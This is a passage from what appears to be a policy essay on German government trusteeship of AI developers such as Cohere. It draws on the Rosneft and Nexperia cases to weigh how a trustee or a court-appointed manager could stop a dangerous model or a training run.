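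The German government wants Cohere to supply public administration and defence, among others, and will soon be one of its shareholders. If the government also became trustee of such a company, it would have to decide, as guardian of public safety, whether to withdraw a model that its own ministries used. Even without a plot, it might keep a dangerous model running because the ministries had come to depend on it, much as it kept extending the Rosneft trusteeship because the alternatives were worse.

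The Dutch arrangement offers some protection because judges chose the people who control Nexperia, and the minister cannot instruct those people to hand over its technology. But the government also lost some control over how the conflict would end. It could suspend its own order as a gesture to China, but it could not offer to return the company. For an AI developer, this tradeoff seems worthwhile, provided that the judges can act on the same day as the minister and have their own experts.

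A trusteeship would help most where the run, the files and the engineers are all in Germany and the parent has no copy of the files. Hardly any advanced developers fit that description today. For the others, an order to the data centre could stop a run in Germany sooner while giving the government less power. A trusteeship would be more useful afterwards, if the managers kept trying to restart the run and someone had to watch them from inside the company.
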